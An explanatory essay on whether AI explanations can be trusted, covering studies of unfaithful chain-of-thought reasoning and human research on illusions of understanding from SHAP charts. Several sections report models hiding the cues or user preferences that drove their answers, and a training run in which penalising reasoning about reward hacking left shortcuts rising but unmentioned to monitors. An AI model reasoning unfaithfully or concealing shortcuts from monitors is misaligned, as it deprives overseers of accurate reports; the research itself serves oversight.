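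Earlier models wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt asked for it, whereas developers train reasoning models to write a long trace before they answer. Anthropic tested two reasoning models in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a cue in the prompt had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in its trace about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

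Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and their traces mentioned the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had no clear relation to model size. It also depended on the cue and on how Young counted a mention. In one count, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The other searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models.

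| Cue pointing to the wrong answer | Mentioned, by the judge's count | Mentioned, by the keyword count |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

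In the professor's row, the result depends heavily on the counting method. Suppose a model writes in its trace that a professor favours C, says it will work the problem out independently, and then argues for C. A keyword search counts this as a mention, but a judge looking for reliance on the professor may not, since the model presents its argument as independent. Both counts are defensible, but the trace would mislead a reader about why the model chose C.

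For the same reason, the higher figures do not show that models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of a mention and possible updates to the model.

Many users never see the trace. Young searched the traces and final answers separately for words related to the cue, which gives only a rough measure. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so someone who reads only that model's final answer would get no hint of the cue's influence.

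### Cues that arrive with the work

In practice, a model is more likely to be influenced by something it reads while doing a task, such as the user's email, than by being told what a Stanford professor thinks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence on 15 open-weight models, including large 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model came across signs of the user's politics. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. They were either a plain summary of the user's views or raw documents, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

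The researchers asked more of the trace than a mention. It had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording that decision:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision to do so, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without recording that decision in the trace.

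Silent following was more common for every model when the preference came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points, and usually more common when the model had to infer the preference. So the reasoning is least complete when an assistant has read a manager's files and adjusted its advice to suit the manager, which is also the situation a busy manager is least likely to notice.

Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of those it did so mostly by making silent following more common for messages. It widened the gap in four other models. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

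Unfaithful reasoning also appears in ordinary use, when nobody has planted anything to influence the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions, such as a model that gives the same yes-or-no answer to two logically opposed questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but still produced such cases. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning when it changes its answer with its reasoning when it keeps it. GPT-4o's reasoning was clearly less similar when the answer changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning showed no detectable difference, so a reader comparing two of its explanations might not be able to tell that something had changed the answer.

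### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model performs an enormous number of operations in parallel, and any written explanation has to leave most of them out. They found that many of the traces that failed the hint experiment passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. When the models were given more computation at answering time, they mentioned the hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to consider a chemical reaction that it would otherwise have overlooked, and that reaction might then settle the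 answer. The trace would omit the professor's opinion but describe the rest correctly.

This is a good objection to treating the percentages as a measure of how often reasoning is false. But for a reader like the refused applicant, whether the trace counts as unfaithful or incomplete matters less than whether it omits a cause she needed to know. For example, a model might refuse her because of her postcode while the trace discusses only her short employment.

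Barez and colleagues don't require a faithful trace to describe every operation, but they want it to include every critical cause. They consider a trace actively misleading if it argues for an answer that the model actually chose because of a cue. They consider a trace still partly useful if the model corrects an error without comment, such as giving a triangle's side first as 16 and later as 13, because the answer is right and any careful reader can spot the inconsistency. A trace that omits a shortcut, like the one in the addition example, is useful once someone has validated it.

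How much the written reasoning matters also depends on the task. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so whatever it does write may not affect the answer. On a problem too long to solve in one pass, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation. Researchers test for this by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the rest goes wrong too. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and connects the role of the reasoning to how difficult the task is. Refusing a loan is probably one of the easier tasks, since a model can decide from a short form without writing any steps.

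Traces can also be good evidence of misconduct without being complete. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. But traces added little in Gema and colleagues' experiment, in which a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and rated how far each answer was tailored to the user. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, and access to the reasoning improved its score by less than 0.02. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning. Reading a trace seems most useful for catching things that the model describes explicitly.

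Researchers often rely on traces for much more than this. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning, and 21.7% were classified as relying on that reasoning as an account of the model's computation or as a safety measure. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 were. The counts depend on how accurately GPT-4o interpreted excerpts, but they suggest that many systems come with an explanation whose faithfulness nobody has tested.

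### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

If traces sometimes reveal bad behaviour, developers could penalise the model whenever its trace describes such behaviour. In October 2026, Google reported what effect this can have, as part of the safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model that Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

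Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the accompanying safety report. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcut-related wording in its reasoning fell by 61% over the same period, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away.

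If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, even though the penalty had made the reasoning look better. Of these, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a similar run where the part of training that gave the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the first run.

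Anthropic's 2025 study found a related problem without penalising models for their reasoning. Models rewarded in training for exploiting a cue learned to do so, but their reasoning traces mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Rewarding results alone doesn't make a model's reasoning faithful, and penalising unwelcome reasoning can make it less faithful.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

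In a more demanding test, the model answers a question and explains its answer. A reader then uses the explanation to predict how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The tester runs the model on that version to check the prediction.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation did not describe the rule the model was using, even though its answer about eagles was correct. In the paper's tests, explanations from the models of the time often led to wrong predictions about the models' other answers, and more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions.

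For the refused applicant, the officer would change four months of employment to nine years and resubmit the form. If the model still refuses, short employment was not enough to explain the refusal. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a version of this test in which the tester changes whatever factors were identified as decisive in the model's reasoning.

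The test needs a comparison group that sees no explanation. Many people would guess that a longer employment record helps, so a correct prediction may reflect common sense about lending. An explanation should get credit only if it makes predictions more accurate than that group's. Some explanations, such as "I considered the whole application", are too vague to support any prediction, so the test cannot show that they are wrong. Success on a few changed questions also leaves others untested, such as the same application from another postcode.

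Language models do poorly when asked what change to the input would have altered their answer. A rejected loan applicant might ask, "What is the smallest change that would have got me the loan?" In experiments on other tasks, models allowed to propose any change usually found one that altered their answer, but it was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they typically proposed one too small to alter the answer. An applicant who followed such advice might do far more than she had to or be refused again. In another set of tests, models did not reason about how they would behave in the changed situation, and prompting them to do so barely helped.

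Researchers can also use the prediction test as a training target. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that lets another model predict its answers to changed questions. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 800 questions with planted cues and tested it on another 800. A monitor reading the reasoning improved its score from 0.47 to 0.82, on a measure that falls if the monitor misses cases or raises false alarms. The run took about two and a half hours and cost $6.25.

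This result is consistent with Google's because the two methods put different pressure on the written reasoning. Google's penalty discouraged writing about shortcuts, whereas the prediction reward discourages leaving out anything that changes the answer. However, the demonstration was a single run, and its test questions contained cues like those in training, so it doesn't establish that the model would also report an influence that nobody had thought to plant.

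### When one model describes another's internals

Another approach is to have a model describe internal activity directly, which OpenAI tried in 2023 in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. A neuron is a single unit inside a model that produces a number for each word the model processes. GPT-4 received passages marked with the activity of one neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and wrote a short description, such as "references to films". GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The description scored higher the closer the predicted numbers were to the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match.

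Only a little over 1,000 of the more than 300,000 neurons received descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher. Most of the other descriptions scored poorly but read just as fluently, so a reader who sees a description without its score cannot tell whether it is good.

A high-scoring description of a neuron can still be misleading. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the neurons behind GPT-4's best-scoring descriptions responded to everything that fitted the description and to nothing else, and whether changing each neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect. A neuron may well be active whenever a text mentions films without affecting what the model writes about them. The Anthropic researchers' swap of one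 addition component for another is therefore stronger evidence than the component's label.

Researchers have since used interventions like that swap to train models to describe themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured, for example, how an answer changes when part of the input is removed or internal activity is altered, then trained models to report the results in words. The trained models also gave useful answers to questions outside the training data. A model generally learned to describe its own computations better than another model did, even a more capable one. This suggests that a model has some usable access to its own workings, and that Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong for models with this training.

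Such training relies on an answer key built from measurements, and if the measurements are wrong, the model learns to repeat the errors. The training also covers narrower questions than "Why did you refuse her?" The loan officer could ask a model trained this way whether the refusal depended on the four-month employment record, but to check the reply, the officer would still have to change the record and run the application again.

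## Why readers feel they understand

A loan officer can check a model's explanation by changing the applicant's employment record and running the application again, but has little reason to do so if the explanation already makes sense. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. Understanding a device is the ability to work out what would happen if part of it were different. The feeling often accompanies this ability but can also occur without it. The psychologist Frank Keil has suggested that people use the feeling to decide when they know enough to stop looking. If so, an explanation that produces only the feeling is harmful as well as uninformative, because it leads readers to stop asking questions.

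### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people's sense of understanding survives an attempt to explain something. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
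3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.

Participants also rated their understanding again along the way. Their ratings dropped sharply, and according to Ylikoski many were shocked by how little they knew. Another team later calculated from two of the experiments that the drop was about half a standard deviation. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for this tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. It is much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People have a fairly good idea of whether they can name a country's capital or retell a film, so the illusion seems to be more than general overconfidence.

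Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, all of which could affect someone reading a chart of influential factors. One is that people mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it. A manager looking at a SHAP chart can read off each factor's share, and may not notice how little she could reconstruct without the chart. Another is that people mistake insight into one level of a system for insight into the levels below. Someone who knows that brakes slow a car may feel that they know how brakes work, and someone who knows a model's inputs and which way each one pushed the score may feel that they know how the model combines them.

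The other two causes make the mistake hard to discover. People seldom know what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't easily test themselves. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their explanations with an expert's, but a reader of a SHAP chart usually can't. People also rarely have to explain how things work, so they have little experience of failing at it.

Psychologists still disagree about why people overrate their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. Gaviria and Corredor found earlier that people overrate their understanding most on topics they feel they ought to know about, but in their 2024 experiment with 255 students, this feeling had no direct effect. They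 also cite a finding that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics, so training does not necessarily prevent an analyst or a physician from making the same mistake.

The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the illusion of understanding could grow when people believe a source knows more than it does, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. It also predicts that the problem will get worse as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

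### Losing confidence about unrelated things

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the first experiment, 240 people lowered their ratings of both the device they had explained and the other five. The usual account of these experiments, that people who try to explain a zip discover gaps in what they know about zips, doesn't explain why the other five ratings fell.

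The second and third experiments added a comparison group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The second used only mechanical devices, while the third mixed devices with natural events, such as how snow forms, and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects Americans.

| Average rating out of 7 | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
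| The thing the participant explained | 3.47 → 3.11 | 4.07 → 3.86 |
| The five other things | 3.47 → 3.03 | 4.01 → 3.59 |
| All six things, after copying out text | 3.56 → 3.37 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

Trying to explain how a zip works apparently made people less sure that they understood snow. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers felt they understood speedometers better afterwards, but they rated their understanding of everything else lower. Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may generalise from one failure to the rest of their knowledge, or the illusion may be a form of general overconfidence after all. Their data do not show which is right. They expect the effect to fade quickly but did not measure how long it lasts.

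People in the copying group lowered their ratings of their own understanding by 0.15 to 0.19 without explaining anything, perhaps because being asked the same question twice makes people more cautious. In research on AI explanations, a small fall in such ratings is therefore weak evidence that someone has noticed a gap in their understanding, and even a larger fall doesn't show where the gap is.

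### SHAP explanations of a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to test whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. A model made of 100 decision trees used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with facts that raised the predicted risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue. Pointing at a fact showed how much it had changed the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependants had lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could also load more requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

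Forty people recruited through a university mailing list did the study over a video call with a supervisor, and another 107 did it online on their own. Most participants in both groups reported no practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name its inputs, 4 meant they knew the inputs' relative importance, and 7 meant they also knew the effects of particular values and how inputs interact.

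| Average self-rating after each stage | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. Taking the test hardly changed their ratings, but seeing which answers were wrong left them less confident than they had been before they saw any explanation.

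The test had eight questions. In six of them, participants placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would get about 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.9 right on average. The online group averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85, so participants had learned something, but both groups beat guessing by less than one question.

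Even that gain may not have come from the SHAP values. The online group had first looked at predictions without explanations, and nobody took the test at that point. A group that saw only predictions throughout might have done as well. The rise in self-ratings from 4.33 to 4.75 may also have come from the extra time participants had spent with the model. The experiment shows that people overrated their understanding after seeing SHAP explanations, but not how much the explanations contributed to the overrating.

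After writing out their understanding, 48% of supervised participants lowered their rating, and the average fell by 0.65. Among online participants, only 25% lowered theirs, and the average fell by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The online drop was about the same as that among Meyers and colleagues' participants after they copied out a description of a bedroom. Asking readers to explain a model back may therefore be a weak safeguard if they do it quickly and nobody responds to what they write.

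Effort is a likely reason for the difference. Supervised participants spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 minutes online. The online participants were also more confident in their test answers, although their errors were larger. But the groups came from different places and earned different pay, so the supervisor's presence may not explain all of these differences. A busy manager glancing at a chart is probably more like the online participants.

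Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how people build a false picture from accurate parts. They looked for simple rules and made a mental note of cases that broke them. One thought it made no sense that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another input, such as gender, also had an effect. Some assumed that each input must push the risk steadily in one direction, and when they found a case where it didn't, they concluded that the AI was illogical. An illusion of understanding can therefore produce unfounded distrust as well as unfounded trust.

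### Empty reasons and irrelevant detail

An explanation may satisfy people even when it has no relevant content. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, 94% agreed when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier. When the favour was larger, 24% agreed with or without this empty reason, compared with 42% when the reason was being in a rush.

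Each version of the small request went to only about 15 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% amounts to five people. In 1985 Valerie Folkes published a partial replication in which people responded to the content of the reason, even for small favours. They were less willing to help when the asker could control the reason. The original result is therefore poor support for the popular conclusion that any "because" will do. It fits better with the idea that people don't examine a reason closely when little is at stake.

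In 2019, Malin Eiband and her colleagues tested empty explanations by giving 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got explanations that contained no information about how the app had chosen. A lender giving this kind of empty explanation might write, "We refused your application because our system assessed your details." People reported similar levels of trust with the empty and the real explanations. With 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't establish that the two kinds work equally well. Choosing a meal is also a low-stakes decision, like letting someone use a photocopier.

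Researchers have studied irrelevant technical detail much more. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge. Some participants saw versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

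People without training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad, but found the bad ones considerably more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. Students taking a neuroscience course showed the same effect, but experts did not. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reproduced the result in 2015, and a 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin found a small but reliable effect. Mentioning the brain affected how satisfied people felt and how well they thought they understood more than it affected verdicts in mock trials.

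A related claim, that brain images make scientific reasoning seem more convincing, has held up less well. In an experiment described in Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, David McCabe and Alan Castel showed people articles with identical text but different illustrations, or none, and asked whether the scientific reasoning made sense. They reported higher ratings for articles with a brain image. When Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people, the image made little or no difference.

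Applying this to AI takes some guesswork because the experiments were about psychology. The neuroscience effect most likely occurs because people take a mention of underlying machinery as a sign of depth, and an AI explanation can easily contain such mentions. An applicant whose refusal letter refers to "a gradient-boosted ensemble" learns nothing from that phrase about why she was refused, just as Weisberg's participants learned nothing about other people's knowledge from the mention of the frontal lobe.

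### When better comprehension lowers trust

If a model is bad, someone who understands it should trust it less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a biased loan model, which recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. The study had 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw the model's decisions seven times, with one kind of chart. They answered questions about what the model would decide and which factors drove the decision, then rated how fair and trustworthy the model was.

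The first part of the study compared six existing kinds of chart. ELI5, a software package, lists each factor's contribution in a coloured table. A ceteris-paribus profile plots how the output would change if one input changed and the rest stayed the same.

| Chart | Comprehension score | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
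| SHAP, single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most after seeing the two charts they understood worst. Across individual participants, comprehension and trust had a modest negative correlation of −0.28, which perceived bias seems to explain. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, each extra point of comprehension went with about 0.63 fewer points of trust. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust once Kaufman and colleagues controlled for perceived bias.

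The comprehension scores depend partly on which questions were asked. A ceteris-paribus profile is not designed to rank factors, so a question about the most influential factor puts its readers at a disadvantage. Xuan and colleagues asked questions that suited such charts better, and they got their best results with a similar chart.

Three follow-up experiments each changed one thing. Adding explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, and people then saw more bias and trusted the model slightly less. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, as it should. In the third experiment, Kaufman and colleagues kept the biased model but changed the chart's design, adding extra plots in one version and removing the axes in the other. More worryingly, the more complicated version made people see less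 bias and trust the model more, while comprehension hardly changed. A company could therefore make a biased model look fairer using a chart with no false numbers.

Unfairness to women is a familiar problem, so people are likely to look for it when a chart lists sex as a factor. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. People might not notice a less familiar fault, such as a penalty for changing jobs, even if they understood the chart well.

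### What satisfaction scores measure

Developers often evaluate explanations by asking users how satisfied they are or how well they understood. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the model, how easy its output was to follow, and whether they would use the chart to explain models to others. The answers had a correlation of 0.33 with scores on a comprehension test, so felt comprehension accounted for roughly a ninth of the variation in scores.

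Ratings also depend on factors unrelated to the explanation. Participants trusted the model much more, and saw less bias in it, when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them. A lender that surveyed only successful applicants would probably get high ratings for its explanations, even though refused applicants, who need the explanations more, would probably rate them lower.

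Suppose the lender tests the six charts and keeps the one that leaves people trusting the model most. Based on Kaufman and colleagues' figures, it would choose the ceteris-paribus profile, which had the lowest perceived bias and almost the lowest comprehension. If it showed people a SHAP table and asked how well they understood, it might get an average rating like the 4.75 out of 7 that Chromik and colleagues found, without learning that the same people could answer fewer than three of eight questions.

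Satisfaction is still worth measuring because people won't use a chart they find confusing or unpleasant, and a low score can reveal an unreadable design. But testing whether an explanation helps people understand a model requires a prediction test with a comparison group, as it does for a language model's own explanations. The lender can test trust similarly, by showing some people a model with a known fault and others a version without it. If both groups trust their model equally, the explanation has not helped people notice the fault.

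## Explanations inside companies: analysts and managers

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about machine learning. In a company, an analyst often runs the explanation software and passes the results to a manager, so someone with training has a chance to catch a misleading explanation before it affects a decision. Experiments suggest that data scientists often fail to notice when an explanation is misleading.

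### Why 38-year-olds seemed to earn more

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether explanation software helped data scientists find faults deliberately placed in a dataset. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what tends to go wrong in their work, then built six common problems into a task. The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as education and occupation.

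One of the problems imitated the common shortcut of filling in missing ages with the average age, which in this dataset was 38. Kaur and colleagues changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes and for nobody else. This raised the share of high earners among people listed as 38, so the model learned to treat that age as a sign of a high income.

The explanation charts correctly showed a spike at 38, which the model did use. By the four questions about the refusal letter, the explanation was faithful, but it seemed to show something false about age and pay. No test of faithfulness would have caught this, so an analyst had to notice that the spike was strange and go back to the data.

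Eleven data scientists worked through the task. Six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and is simple enough to plot directly. The other five had a more complex model with SHAP charts. Everyone got a printed tutorial. The marking was generous, because participants got credit for a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it or asked for more tests.

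| Planted problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| The same employer listed under three names, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report an average of 2.5 problems out of six, though the counts in their table give a slightly higher average. Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

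Even the average of 2.5 overstates how useful the charts were. People could notice the age of the data without any chart, because they were asked directly whether the model would still work today. The four faults in the data itself were harder to notice, and the group noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44.

One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant was using the GAM, a model that people can read directly, and still made the mistake. Another participant ran a separate statistical test on age, as a careful analyst should. The result matched SHAP's, so the participant concluded that all was good and gave confidence ratings of 7. But the test used the same damaged data, so the match was no evidence that the data were sound.

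Some participants trusted the software because of its reputation. One did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a good reason. Only two were less trusting and made little use of the tool, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

### Charts with the labels rearranged

Kaur and colleagues then ran an online survey of 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the inputs with the least effect appeared most important.

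People shown the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were not ignoring the content altogether. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and few people in either group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the software. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for use in practice. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated it as ready, 14% were neutral and 18% gave low ratings.

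For a company, the readiness rating matters most because it is closest to what an analyst reports to a manager. Many analysts might have private doubts about a model and still recommend it. The survey may exaggerate this problem, because participants received a $20 gift card, had no product of their own at stake, and saw ready-made results instead of exploring the data themselves. The survey also had only about 50 people for each combination of software and chart, so it could have missed a small difference in readiness ratings.

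The written answers show how people made sense of the rearranged charts. One participant pieced together a story about a college-educated, married white person with a full-time job in the private sector, and decided that a high income for such a person "makes actual sense". That is probably true, but the participant came up with the explanation, since a chart with the wrong names on it could not have confirmed it.

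Kaur and colleagues also asked participants what the charts' axes represented. One axis on every kind of chart showed a score for how much an input contributed. At most 5.6% of participants described this score accurately, and about half did not understand the charts at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the correct answers. In the earlier loan example, the first mistake would mean reading income's attribution of 0.20 as the applicant's score, which was 0.6.

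The GAM's users answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP's users and found the task less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when they saw rearranged charts. This supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read, although some of the GAM's users also failed to catch the spike at 38.

### Does experience protect analysts?

In the survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and gave lower readiness ratings. Experience had weak negative correlations with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). Individuals often did not fit the pattern. One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in income in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in rearranged charts.

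In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore data on Titanic passengers, using SHAP charts of a model that predicted who survived. The participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model's outputs.

The novices used SHAP as their guide. They spent longer on the tutorial, studied each chart and went back to the charts before answering. The experts started from their own ideas about the data and used SHAP to check those ideas. They typically read one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest and relied on their first impressions. The novices got 80.9% of the questions right and the experts 74.2%, but both groups were about equally confident.

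The novices' lead of 6.7 points is less than one question out of ten and could easily be chance. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of 16 to 17 points, so the standard error of the difference between groups is about 7 points. The experts were also not veterans, since everyone in the study was between 21 and 30. Participants counted as experts if they scored at least 67% on a test of AI literacy and an interview confirmed it. The questions rewarded careful reading of the charts, which suited the novices' approach, and did not test whether people would notice that a chart was misleading. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that an experienced analyst will at least read the chart correctly.

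Each approach led to its own mistakes. Women were far more likely than men to survive the Titanic, but one novice misremembered a chart as showing the opposite and thought that an individual prediction fitted this reversed pattern.

Some of the experts noticed odd results, which arose because the model had fit too closely to a few unusual passengers. Several wrongly blamed SHAP and took the results as another reason to ignore the charts. Only two saw that the fault lay in the data and the model, and that SHAP had helped to reveal it.

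Expertise therefore seems to make people less likely to believe a chart, but doubting a chart is different from finding out what is wrong. A novice who sees the spike at 38 might accept that 38-year-olds earn more, and an expert might decide that SHAP is unreliable. Neither would tell the manager that somebody had filled in the missing ages badly. Naqvi and colleagues suggest having novices and experts work together, since novices look at everything and experts question what they see, but did not test such teams.

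### What the manager receives

Kaur and colleagues asked their survey participants how they would persuade a customer that the model should or should not be deployed. Participants who had become suspicious tended to argue against deployment. Many who favoured it would have shown the customer the charts along with the stories they had built from them, and some would have asked the customer to trust their judgement. The customer would therefore get a neater account than the analyst started with, because those stories omit the confusion about what the scores meant.

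An analyst's confidence gives a manager some indication of how accurately the analyst has read a chart. In the survey, people's confidence that they understood the charts had a correlation of 0.49 with how accurately they read them, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The corresponding figure was somewhat lower for the mostly inexperienced participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study. But an analyst who reads a chart perfectly can still miss a fault in the data behind it.

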